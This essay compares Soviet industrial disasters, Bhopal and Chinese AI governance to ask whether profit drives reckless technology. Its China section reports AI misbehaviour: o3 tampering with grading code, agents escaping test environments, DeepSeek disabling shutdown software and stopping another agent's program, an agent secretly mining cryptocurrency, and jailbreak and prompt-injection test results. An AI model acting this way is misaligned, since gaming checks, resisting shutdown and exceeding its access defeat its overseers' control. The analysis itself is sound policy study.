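When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the state had owned all large industry for decades, and nobody could get rich from a factory's dividends. If private profit were the main cause of reckless technology, Soviet engineers should have been unusually careful. The reader who answered Lovely online cited Soviet accidents as evidence that they were not. How strong that evidence is against blaming profit depends on what Soviet managers were working for instead.

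### Targets, bonuses and losses

The Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, set the priorities behind the plan targets that ministries passed down to each enterprise. According to Harrison (2010), in *Forging Success*, a director who missed his monthly target by 1 percent lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 percent of his basic salary, and in some cases up to 200 percent. Other managers shared in the bonus, so they had a reason to help him reach the target or appear to have reached it.

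Suppose, with invented figures, that a director earns 2,000 roubles a month, plus 800 if his factory makes 100 tractors. It makes 99. If he counts next month's first tractor in this month's total, he keeps the 800 roubles and starts the new month one behind. Maintenance and waste disposal earn him nothing, and may lose him the bonus if they stop the production line. Factories therefore rushed at the end of each month or year, a habit Russians called storming.

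If an enterprise lost money, the state usually covered the loss with subsidies, tax relief or easy credit. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this a soft budget constraint, and he saw a milder form of it in mixed economies. It could make a plant safer or less safe, because a plant that cannot go bankrupt can afford repairs but also has less to lose from an accident. The state forgave financial losses much more readily than missed targets, so directors had reason to avoid repairs that meant shutting down a plant, even when there was money for them.

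### Meat in Riazan

In December 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, launched a campaign to match American meat consumption per person by 1965, which required raising deliveries from 8 million tons a year to more than 20 million. Aleksei Larionov, the party leader in Riazan, a rural province near Moscow, promised enormous increases. Khrushchev praised him in public, and other provinces made similar promises.

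Reported deliveries rose sharply. Farms slaughtered much of their livestock, including horses. Officials counted the same meat several times as it moved between provinces, and they counted future deliveries as already made. But the meat did not reach consumers, and in January 1961 the fraud became a national scandal. Larionov shot himself, and the government introduced prison terms of up to three years for false accounting.

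Reported deliveries were a proxy for the meat people had to eat. Officials raised reported deliveries by slaughtering animals that would have supplied meat in later years, and no shareholder gained from it. OpenAI's o3 did something similar when it tampered with the code that graded its work. Larionov could have stated the real goal, and o3 could have generated a correct description of it.

Severe punishment did not stop false reporting. After a decree in 1946, Soviet courts convicted 242 of the 249 people they tried over four months and sentenced four to death. But superiors needed good figures too, so they often protected the managers below them, and employees who exposed a fraud could expect retaliation. Emigrants interviewed by Western researchers thought small falsifications were routine and large ones rare.

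Soviet plan targets are also relevant to O'Neill's proposal of a satisficing economy, because a target of 100 tractors is a minimum standard and managers still cheated to reach it.

### Chernobyl

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 was an RBMK, a Soviet design with two dangerous faults. One involved the water that cooled the core, which also absorbed some of the neutrons that kept the chain reaction going. Steam absorbed fewer neutrons, so when the water boiled, the reaction sped up and boiled more water. Other effects held this in check in normal running, but not at low power with most of the control rods raised.

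The second fault was in the control rods, which absorb neutrons and slow the reaction. Below each rod hung a length of graphite. When an operator lowered a fully raised rod, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the channel before the absorbing part had much effect. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the emergency shutdown could briefly speed up the reaction in the lower part of the core. Full insertion took 18 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for the emergency system that engineers installed after the accident.

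Some people in the Soviet nuclear industry knew about these faults. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, includes a Soviet commission's account of who knew what:

- In 1975 an accident at the Leningrad plant, the first with RBMK reactors, released radioactivity. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect, but experts who studied the accident understood that the design was responsible. In 1976 they called for more work on emergency shutdown. Nobody told the people running RBMK plants the real cause.
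- In late 1983 engineers starting new reactors at Ignalina in Lithuania, and at Chernobyl itself, measured the fault in the rods.
- The chief design engineer told the other plants, promised to change the design and recommended a limit on how many rods operators could raise fully. He made no changes, and the plants did not adopt the limit. Apparently many people thought the dangerous conditions would never occur.

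The Chernobyl accident happened during a test of whether a turbine slowing down after a power cut could run the cooling pumps until diesel generators took over. Engineers should have done this test before the reactor entered service in December 1983. According to *Prelude*, published by WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power, the director, Viktor Bryukhanov, signed a statement on 31 December that all the tests had succeeded. Without it, thousands of employees could have missed bonuses of up to three months' pay. Later attempts at the test failed, so engineers tried again in April 1986.

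The operators began to prepare for the test on 25 April, but the grid controller in Kiev asked them to wait because he needed the power. The delay lasted about nine hours and left the test to a night shift that was less prepared for it. The reactor's power then fell almost to zero. The operators could raise it only to 200 megawatts, although the test plan required at least 700, and they raised nearly all the control rods to keep it there. The rules required the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, but there were only 8, according to a calculation made after the accident. The operators probably didn't know this, because the equipment that calculated the number was 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes.

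Thirty-six seconds after the Chernobyl test began, an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, which sent control rods into the reactor. Within seconds, the power surged and the reactor exploded. The IAEA thinks the rods were probably decisive, though it is not certain what started the surge. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and estimates of later cancer deaths range from thousands to tens of thousands.

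The National Security Archive's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* is a translation of notes from the Politburo's 3 July discussion of the causes. Boris Shcherbina, who led the government inquiry, described the fault in the rods. He said that Bryukhanov had earned double salary for meeting the electricity quota, and that other employees' pay also depended on output. Bryukhanov said he had not known why the rules required 15 rods, or that something similar had happened at Leningrad.

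In August Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that the main cause was an "extremely improbable combination" of violations by the staff. They admitted some design faults, including the danger from steam (Los Angeles Times, *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*), but did not mention the rods. Western analysts worked out the problem with the rods for themselves, and Soviet experts acknowledged it in 1987.

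The foreign experts at Vienna found the Soviet account plausible and did not look for other explanations. In 1992 the same advisory group put more of the blame on the reactor's design and on weak regulation. Some of the supposed violations broke no rule, since nothing forbade running at low power or using all eight main pumps. The group still strongly criticised the staff for changing the plan during the test. Outsiders who investigate an AI company face a similar difficulty, because most of their evidence comes from the company.

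Soviet regulators could not resist the pressure for output. The state committee that oversaw nuclear safety had grown out of a department of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design, and the authorities had approved the design even though it broke many of their own rules. American reactors had an outside regulator and Soviet ones did not, which probably matters more than whether managers earn bonuses for making a profit or for meeting a quota.

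### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, began dying of anthrax. The army was producing the bacteria there for weapons. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* explains that staff removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. The machines ran as usual for several hours, and spores drifted over a ceramics factory and a nearby town.

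Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths, while *Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness in Ambulatory Care Setting* gives 77 confirmed cases of inhalational anthrax and 68 deaths. The true total is uncertain because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. Officials blamed contaminated meat, which was believable because animals carry anthrax. But people who eat infected meat usually develop a different form of the disease from people who breathe in spores.

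The American biologist Matthew Meselson found the meat story plausible in the 1980s. In 1992, after the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, had admitted that the military was responsible, Meselson led a team to the city. The team found that on one day in early April 1979, most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military site. Animals had died further along the same line. Local pathologists had kept tissue from the victims, and *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* reports an anthrax genome sequenced from such tissue.

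The Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned this kind of work from 1975. The treaty had no inspectors, and diplomats had failed to find the programme before a release of perhaps a few milligrams of spores exposed it. A treaty that limited AI training without inspection could fail in the same way, though a large data centre is harder to hide than a biological weapons facility.

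### Mayak beside Hanford

The Mayak plant, also in the Urals, made plutonium for Soviet bombs. Its liquid waste gave off heat, so the storage tanks needed cooling. One tank's cooling failed, and the staff did not repair it in time. The liquid evaporated, and on 29 September 1957 the dry salts exploded with a force of at least tens of tons of TNT. Radioactive material fell along a strip about 300 kilometres long.

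The authorities evacuated about 10,000 people, some of them more than a year later, without telling them why. The exiled Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev described the accident in a British magazine in 1976, and the Soviet government acknowledged it only in 1989. The CIA had known about it for years and also kept quiet, possibly to protect the reputation of nuclear power in the United States.

The historian Kate Brown's book *Plutopia* compares Mayak with Hanford, a plutonium plant in Washington state that the US government owned and private contractors ran. In the Carnegie Council interview *Plutopia* (2017), Brown said that each plant had released about 350 million curies of radioactivity, compared with 50 to 100 million from Chernobyl. Physics World gives her book's figure as at least 200 million for each plant. By either figure, the two plants released similar amounts. But a curie measures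 only how fast atoms decay, so the totals don't show how many people the radiation harmed.

No tank at Hanford exploded like the one at Mayak, but Hanford's managers contaminated the surrounding area both deliberately and by accident. In December 1949 they released several thousand curies of radioactive iodine in one night, largely to practise detecting Soviet plants, and did not tell the people living downwind. Nuclear Risks' *Hanford, USA*, by another campaign group, says the plant pumped contaminated water into the Columbia River until 1971. Residents learned about most of this in 1986, when the government released thousands of pages of records.

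Brown thinks that each plant influenced the other. She told the Northwest News Network's *Twin Atomic Cities* (2013) that the Soviets had a good idea of what happened at Hanford and reasoned that "if the Americans are cutting corners on waste then we do too". According to the Wilson Center's summary of her findings, most residents of both plants' closed towns were content to give up political rights in return for material security. Good housing and pay may have discouraged the people best placed to notice the danger from speaking up.

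The main difference came later, when the state of Washington could bargain with the federal government over the clean-up, while the people near Mayak had no one to bargain for them in this way. Street Roots' *Feds possibly routing nuclear waste through Oregon* reports that state and federal agencies have recently negotiated a new clean-up agreement. The agencies still have to deal with 56 million gallons of waste from 177 underground tanks.

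### Cotton and the Aral Sea

The Aral Sea in Central Asia was once the world's fourth-largest lake. From the 1960s Soviet planners diverted more and more water from the two rivers that fed it to irrigate cotton. They expected the lake to shrink and judged that cotton would be worth more than the fish. By 2007 the lake covered about a tenth of its earlier area. The fishing industry had collapsed, and wind blew salt and pesticides from the dry lake bed over nearby towns.

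The planners' canals worked as intended, so the disaster was not an accident, and its closest parallel is AI that serves its owners. Some of the reported harvest was also fictitious, because officials in Uzbekistan billed Moscow for years for cotton that nobody had grown. After 1991, independent Uzbekistan kept irrigating cotton from the same rivers because it needed the export earnings.

### Bhopal

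In December 1984, about 40 tonnes of poisonous gas escaped from a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India. The American company Union Carbide owned just over half of the firm that ran the factory. The Indian government at first counted about 3,800 deaths, and some later estimates exceed 15,000.

The factory in Bhopal was losing money, and its managers had cut staff and maintenance. They had switched off the refrigeration that kept the chemical cool, and two of the systems meant to contain a leak were not working. Water got into a tank and started a violent reaction. Three months earlier, company safety inspectors had warned that water could cause such a reaction in similar tanks in West Virginia. The warning did not reach Bhopal, just as the truth about an earlier accident at the Leningrad nuclear plant did not reach the operators at Chernobyl.

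Union Carbide blamed a saboteur among the workers. In 1989 it settled for $470 million, less than $1,000 for each of the more than half a million officially recognised victims. The pursuit of profit clearly contributed to this disaster. A soft budget constraint would have removed the need to save money on refrigeration, but it would not have made anybody pass on the warning.

### Comparing rates

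These disasters cannot show which system was more dangerous, because they were picked from cases where something went wrong. Soviet accident rates would help, but officials had reason to hide accidents, and many did. According to WISE International, the Soviet energy minister decreed in April 1985 that the media should not publish information about harm from the energy industry.

One useful figure the Politburo did receive in 1986 was Chernobyl's 104 emergency shutdowns between 1981 and 1985. Two of its reactors ran throughout those years, a third from the end of 1981 and the fourth from the end of 1983, so the rate was about 6.5 per reactor per year. A typical American reactor had about seven in 1980, though the two countries may have counted differently. By this measure Chernobyl looked ordinary. A count of small failures may be a poor guide to the chance of a very large one, and the same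 could be true of AI companies' incident reports.

Pollution is easier to compare. In the late 1980s East Germany emitted about 5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, and West Germany about 1 million, although it had almost four times as many people and a much larger economy. East Germany relied on brown coal with a high sulphur content. But West Germany had emitted about 3 million tonnes a year at the start of the decade, and its emissions fell after public alarm about dying forests led to a 1983 law that made power stations clean their smoke. East Germany had made its environmental data secret in 1982.

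West German companies cleaned their smoke because voters and parliament forced them to, not because they wanted to make money. East Germans had no comparable way to force their state to do the same. Every Soviet-type economy was also a one-party state, so the figures cannot be used to separate the effect of planning from that of dictatorship.

### What the cases imply for AI

In each Soviet case, people took or ignored serious risks even though nobody owned shares in the result, so profit is not the only cause of reckless technology. This weakens the argument that public ownership would make AI laboratories safe. A ministry could reward a laboratory's director for releasing a model by the end of the year, much as Bryukhanov's superiors rewarded him for producing electricity.

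The cases provide much less evidence about misaligned goals, because reactors and anthrax spores have no goals. In Carlsmith's terms, they concern the step where people deploy a dangerous system or fail to contain it. Riazan is the closest parallel to faulty training, and it supports the view that any system of rewards can encourage the wrong behavior. But the officials there already had their own interests, and an AI system might get its goals in a different way.

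Chernobyl's operators relied on a shutdown button that nobody had shown to work in the state the reactor was in. An AI developer may likewise rely on a way of shutting down an agent that it has tested only in ordinary conditions. A private company could easily make the same mistake.

### The arms race and the meaning of socialism

One reply is that the Soviet Union was racing against a richer capitalist power. That race explains much of what happened at Mayak and Sverdlovsk. It also explains part of Chernobyl, because the RBMK descended from reactors that made plutonium, and Shcherbina told the Politburo that planners had assumed in 1956 that the reliability of those reactors would carry over. It does not explain the Aral Sea or the signature on 31 December.

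Anyone who gives this reply concedes that rivalry between states can cause recklessness even without private owners, which is a large concession in a debate about AI.

Another reply is that the Soviet Union was never socialist. In the late 1940s the British Marxist Tony Cliff called it state capitalist, because officials controlled the factories, workers could not choose their managers, and the state held down living standards to compete with the West. Marxists have good reasons for drawing this distinction, but they then have to accept that abolishing private ownership did not remove the danger, and that "capitalism" now includes economies without capitalists. Their claim about capitalism becomes a claim about whether the people who bear a risk can refuse it.

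That version is more plausible, and the Soviet record cannot disprove it. A democratic socialist country might have had a free press, independent inspectors and trade unions able to stop a dangerous test. But Hanford and Bhopal were both in democracies. Secrecy kept Hanford's neighbours ignorant, and a local journalist in Bhopal warned about the factory from 1982 without effect. Even in Soviet Ukraine, a newspaper reported bad construction at Chernobyl a month before the explosion.

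France is closer to what such a socialist has in mind, at least for electricity. Its government nationalised the industry in 1946 and in 1974 planned a rapid switch to nuclear power. The state company built more than 50 reactors, and none has had an accident on the scale of Chernobyl, although fuel melted in older reactors at Saint-Laurent in 1969 and 1980. The safety inspectors worked inside the industry ministry for most of that time, so independent regulation alone does not explain France's good record. French engineers also began with an American design that other countries had already run for years, an advantage that no AI developer has.

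## Chinese developers under party-state oversight

China's record can show how a communist party handles capable AI, unlike that of the Soviet Union, which collapsed decades before anyone could build such a system. Chinese companies make many of the strongest models outside the United States, and the party-state can halt a company far more abruptly than Western governments usually can. If AI is dangerous because nobody restrains the companies that build it, Chinese developers ought to be more careful than American ones.

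### Who owns the laboratories

None of China's leading developers is a state-owned enterprise. DeepSeek belongs mostly to its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and his hedge fund paid for its early models. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is publicly traded in New York and Hong Kong. Kimi's maker, Moonshot, is a privately funded Beijing start-up, and Alibaba disclosed in 2024 that it had bought about 36 percent of Moonshot.

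Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, has closer ties to the state. Researchers at Tsinghua, a public university, founded it in 2019, and several city governments' funds later bought stakes. It is also under heavy pressure from the stock market. According to an assessment of its GLM-5.2 model by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI 2026), the company listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion. By July it was worth about $65 billion, although its 2025 revenue was only $105 million. Even if revenue doubled in 2026, as it has every year since 2022, the company's July value would be about 300 times its annual sales. OpenAI's valuation in November was about 30 times its annualized third-quarter sales.

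The state funds some laboratories directly, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. These laboratories publish research, tests and open models, but private companies have trained China's strongest systems.

### How the party-state can intervene

Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before offering the Chinese public a chatbot or any other generative AI service that could sway public opinion. Officials can delay a launch by reviewing it slowly, so companies try to satisfy them in advance.

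The party also has members inside the companies, and its constitution requires a party organisation in any workplace with at least three full party members. A party committee in a private company usually has no formal vote on business decisions, but it passes on official priorities. In a few cases the state has bought a golden share, a tiny stake that carries unusual rights. In 2021 a firm owned by state bodies bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. A fund linked to the CAC later bought 1 percent of an Alibaba media subsidiary. Both subsidiaries distribute news or video, so the state probably bought the stakes to control content.

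The government also influences developers through money, chips, electricity and staff. State funds invest in start-ups. According to press reports in 2025, regulators told large companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips, and some provinces cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips. Officials reportedly advised leading AI researchers not to visit the United States, and some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. These measures seem intended to promote self-sufficiency and protect secrets, but a government that influences who gets chips and electricity could use that influence to limit a training run.

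### What the regulators look for

The most specific requirements concern what models say. Under a 2024 standard for filing, a developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", and the others include discrimination and infringements of people's rights. At least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it is supposed to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of harmless ones. The standard included an instruction to pay attention to AI that might deceive people or copy itself, but no test or pass mark for either.

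The filing rules also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China, so they apply too late to catch many failures of control. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and a Chinese company running the same test would not yet have had to file anything.

Rules on humanlike AI services, such as chatbot companions, took effect in July 2026. Under the draft that the CAC published in December 2025, providers would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous chat, and have a human take over when a user spoke of suicide. They could not design services with the goal of making users emotionally dependent or replacing human company. Few Western governments have gone this far. The rules address a real harm, which arises when AI serves its owner at users' expense, but they do little about AI that deceives its owner.

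Chinese officials have nonetheless written about loss of control for several years. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, traces the official wording. In September 2024, a safety framework issued under the CAC's guidance mentioned future AI that might acquire resources, replicate itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 revision added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first, and made "preventing loss of control" one of its principles. Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control".

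The latest revision, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, is much more concrete. The framework treats loss of control partly as something that has already begun. It describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke out of a test environment into real systems to raise their scores. It also warns that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and that people may not be able to foresee or control how fast this happens.

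TC260's framework also names innovation as the first priority and lists foreign export controls among AI's inherent safety risks. TC260 clearly worries both about technology escaping human beings and about technology escaping the order of state and society, although *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean commentary in OhmyNews, attributes the first worry to Americans and the second to China's government. But a regulator with limited staff cannot give equal attention to ideological security, misleading content and agents that resist shutdown.

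The framework is not binding either, but regulators can use it as a yardstick, the law scholar Wen Yuheng said in a state television interview reproduced in 陈 (2026), *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*. In May 2026 the CAC and two other agencies issued guidelines on agents that call on developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and say that users should keep the final decision. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, said it would be the first in the world.

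Until that standard is in force, binding requirements to test models mainly cover content, and the warnings about deception and shutdown remain advice. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led benchmark, begun in July, that also targets everyday faults, such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Rules elsewhere are not much stricter. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but the developers largely decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable.

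### What Chinese developers publish

Outsiders can most easily check whether a company publishes its safety tests. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a count by SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, covering 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 models had a published safety result that readers could match to them, and only nine had one by launch. DeepSeek published safety tests of its R1 model in the journal *Nature* about eight months after releasing it.

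The figure may understate how much safety testing the companies do. According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), SemiAnalysis did not credit a flagship model's results to its smaller versions, and it ignored general statements that a company had run tests. SemiAnalysis warned that a company may have run a test without publishing the result, and that companies name their versions too differently for a fair ranking. The count also leaves out American companies, so it cannot show that Chinese companies publish less than American ones.

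Many American developers also publish a frontier risk policy, which sets out the dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. By the end of 2025 DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu had published none, although Zhipu had promised one at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. The nearest Chinese equivalent came from a public laboratory, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which released a framework with Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework sets "red lines" for abilities such as self-replication and strategic deception. The laboratory then tested recent models and reported that none had crossed a red line, but it has no power to stop a company whose model does.

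The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, has graded companies on safety since 2024. In its December 2025 index, the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI got C+, while Meta and xAI got D, the same grade as the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu. Alibaba, also Chinese, got D−. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an AFP report on the summer 2026 edition, says that three Chinese companies were again in the bottom half, but the French company Mistral came last.

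A panel of seven experts assigns the grades using public documents and a questionnaire, which Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer. The index therefore rewards openness, and a company that tested carefully in secret would score badly.

Concordia AI describes Chinese safety research more favourably than company practice. In its 2025 survey *State of AI Safety in China*, it counted about 26 Chinese papers a month on the safety of advanced AI, up from about 11 a year earlier. The count does not measure whether developers apply this research. Concordia also works with Chinese laboratories, which gives it good access but makes it less detached.

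### What tests of Chinese models found

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with. When testers used a common technique for getting around refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly harmful requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as the American models did.

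CAISI had instructions to help maintain American leadership in AI, and the commerce secretary introduced the results as proof that "American AI dominates", which is a reason for caution about its choice of tests. However, its main finding about safeguards fits a simple explanation: DeepSeek had trained its models to avoid topics the state forbids, but resistance to misuse requires separate work, and no regulator had tested the models strictly for it.

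Kimi K3 is a better check because Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) helped evaluate it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which the model tried to break into a simulated corporate network with no defenders. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying, but the study cannot show whether the American models' safeguards were stronger, because the evaluators had switched those off to measure the models' full ability.

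The assessment came out on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and four days before Moonshot planned to publish its weights. In August, Kimi K3 bypassed the isolation of a British test environment, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic and OpenAI reported similar escapes by their own models that summer.

The tests most relevant to loss of control are 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash that Fangcun AI, a Beijing organisation, ran in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. When warned that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests. That fell to 2 percent when it was explicitly told to allow the shutdown. In a long task, it also stopped another agent's program to free up memory, after being told not to interfere. It did better than earlier DeepSeek models on several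 tests, including one on blackmail. In Anthropic's earlier blackmail tests, DeepSeek-R1 had done about as badly as some American models.

Fangcun took no money or special access from DeepSeek, which makes its findings more credible. The main caveat is that the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested, so its ordinary behaviour could be better or worse. Together with the American incidents, the results suggest that party oversight has not removed the technical fault. They do not show how much risk Chinese companies take with a faulty model, because the companies' internal limits and most of their accidents are not public.

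### How oversight could lower the risk

The strongest reason to expect the party-state to make AI safer is that it can stop a company at once. In November 2020, regulators suspended the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before it was due to raise more than $34 billion. In 2021 they removed the ride-hailing service Didi from app stores days after it listed in New York, and kept it off them for about 18 months. No American government has taken comparable action against a leading AI company. Two courts disagreed over the US defence department's ban on Anthropic, which was a much smaller step.

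If Xi Jinping decided that training runs above a certain size were too dangerous, the big Chinese laboratories would probably stop them within days, which would end the race within China. But officials would first have to recognise the danger. In two earlier crackdowns on technology companies, they acted on familiar concerns about financial risk and data security, and the crackdown on Ant also followed a speech in which Alibaba's founder criticised the regulators.

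Until the government uses this power, Chinese companies compete as hard as any others. The 857 releases that SemiAnalysis counted average about one every two and a half days, though many were variants of the same model. The government has also given companies reasons to hurry by setting a target in 2025 for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent use by 2027. Provincial officials compete to meet such targets, much as Soviet managers did.

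The party may also be more cautious about uncontrolled systems than elected governments are, since it has spent decades preventing any organisation from acting independently of it. An AI agent that ignored its instructions would be an obvious threat. The safety frameworks support this reading, though CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that policymakers mostly see AI as powerful but governable. That confidence may lead them to permit more AI than they would if they doubted they could govern it.

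The hedge fund behind DeepSeek gave its founder more freedom from investors than most start-up founders have. Not all Chinese developers have this freedom, as Zhipu's share price shows. The state can restrain shareholders when it chooses, but it also wants them to keep funding AI.

### How oversight could raise the risk

The party judges AI partly by whether China is catching up with the United States. CNA reports that after Dario Amodei called in September for a slower pace of AI development, an editorial in the state newspaper *China Daily* described Sam Altman and Elon Musk's support for the idea as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. The *Global Times*, also a state newspaper, called it a "Cold War playbook". Their suspicion is understandable, given American limits on chip exports. But a developer in Beijing who privately agreed with Amodei would find it hard to say so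 once state newspapers had called the idea a foreign plot.

Weak independent criticism makes faults harder to find. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new illness, later identified as Covid-19. An engineer who noticed that a model was hiding its abilities would have reason to fear similar treatment. The comparison has limits, because Fangcun published its criticism of DeepSeek, Concordia works openly, and officials now discuss rogue agents. But Fangcun and Concordia work with the state's tolerance, and no outside group is known to have had the kind of access to a Chinese company that METR's investigators had at OpenAI.

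Secrecy could also hide accidents, as it did at the Leningrad nuclear plant. Chinese officials may well learn of an incident quickly, since rules in force since November 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the government within hours. But other developers and the public might never hear of it, and so could not learn from it.

Chinese researchers have voluntarily disclosed at least one case of an AI agent acting without instructions. In a technical paper, a team linked to Alibaba reported that an agent called ROME had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer during training and used the team's chips to mine cryptocurrency. The company's security alerts caught the activity. The disclosure was a short passage in a long paper about training methods.

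Testing what a model says does not in itself make the model less safe, but it takes time and expertise that could go to other safety work. Companies may also come to believe that safety means passing an inspection with known questions. A model with hidden goals could pass every political question on a test, and a developer who had worked hard for that result might find it reassuring.

### What the state cannot take back

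Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights. Nobody can recall the copies, so the government loses most of its power to halt a dangerous system once the weights are published. Publication also weakens the party's control of speech. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* points out that users can remove the propaganda the Chinese government requires, along with the safety guardrails. The American company Perplexity removed the propaganda from DeepSeek-R1 in February 2025, within weeks of the model's release. TC260 acknowledges these weaknesses of open models, but it also criticises closed ones because outsiders cannot inspect their safety rules.

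That criticism has some merit. Openness lets foreign governments and Chinese volunteers examine these models without the company's permission. Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents because the more restricted American models were less useful.

The benefit shrinks as the models improve. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas the lag was six to ten months through most of 2025. That leaves defenders less time to prepare before anyone can download a model with new hacking abilities. If the party-state put control first, it would probably stop companies from publishing their strongest models. It has so far accepted the loss of control in return for foreign users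 and influence, and a profit-seeking company might have made the same choice.

### The dialogue with the United States

Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI, which the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the first meeting would take place by November. The agreement also includes a channel for warnings about AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

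Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from Russian state media, quotes Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, as saying in November that he expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release under the plan. The incident channel would let either side warn the other promptly. Bessent said that when the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both his account and that of the Chinese state news agency, which said Xi urged both countries to keep AI under human control. Bessent also said that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

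A warning channel between governments addresses one of the weaknesses of secret oversight. In 1986, after Sweden detected fallout from Chernobyl before Moscow admitted the accident, governments agreed on a treaty that requires states to notify others of nuclear accidents that could affect them. The treaty has worked as a channel, but radiation is easy to detect from abroad, so a state that stays silent is likely to be caught. Nobody can detect from abroad that an AI agent in a Beijing or San Francisco laboratory has tried to escape. A government that reported such an incident would also reveal to its rival how capable its systems are and where they are weak.

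Exchanging testing methods is easier because it helps both sides and reveals less. It might also move Chinese testing away from speech, if regulators adopted the other side's tests for deception and resistance to shutdown. Nothing announced so far would limit how fast either country trains new models or let one check the other's claims.

### Whether China tests development without capitalism

China differs from the United States mainly in that its government has nearly unlimited authority to stop a developer. In both countries, AI companies are mostly privately owned, sell to customers, and can make their founders very rich. The Chinese state does somewhat more to coordinate development by steering investment and setting targets, but the companies' rewards are similar. Chinese developers are therefore poor evidence about what would happen if nobody profited from AI, but better evidence about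 whether such government authority makes companies careful.

Even that comparison is confounded, because the Chinese and American industries influence each other. The White House claims that Moonshot built Kimi K3 partly by training it on the outputs of an Anthropic model, though Semafor reports that some experts doubt this. American companies cite Chinese progress as a reason not to slow down.

The public laboratories in Shanghai and Beijing are closer to noncommercial development than China's private companies are. They have produced some of the country's most serious work on dangerous capabilities, but private companies have built its most dangerous models, so it is untested whether the laboratories would stay cautious if they were in the lead.

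The most informative evidence about party oversight would be a decision to hold back a powerful model because it might escape control, even though doing so weakened China's position. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for a similar reason in September 2026, despite commercial pressure and without a government order. No comparable decision by a Chinese regulator has become public. The government may have made one in private, and foreigners would be unlikely to know.

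## Economies planned by computer and the objective given to the planner

China's government sets targets and steers money, but Chinese companies still decide most of what to make based on prices and customer demand. Some socialists want to replace the market with a plan that computers calculate, and better AI has made the idea look more practical. The computers would need a goal, and a mistake in that goal could affect every farm and factory at once.

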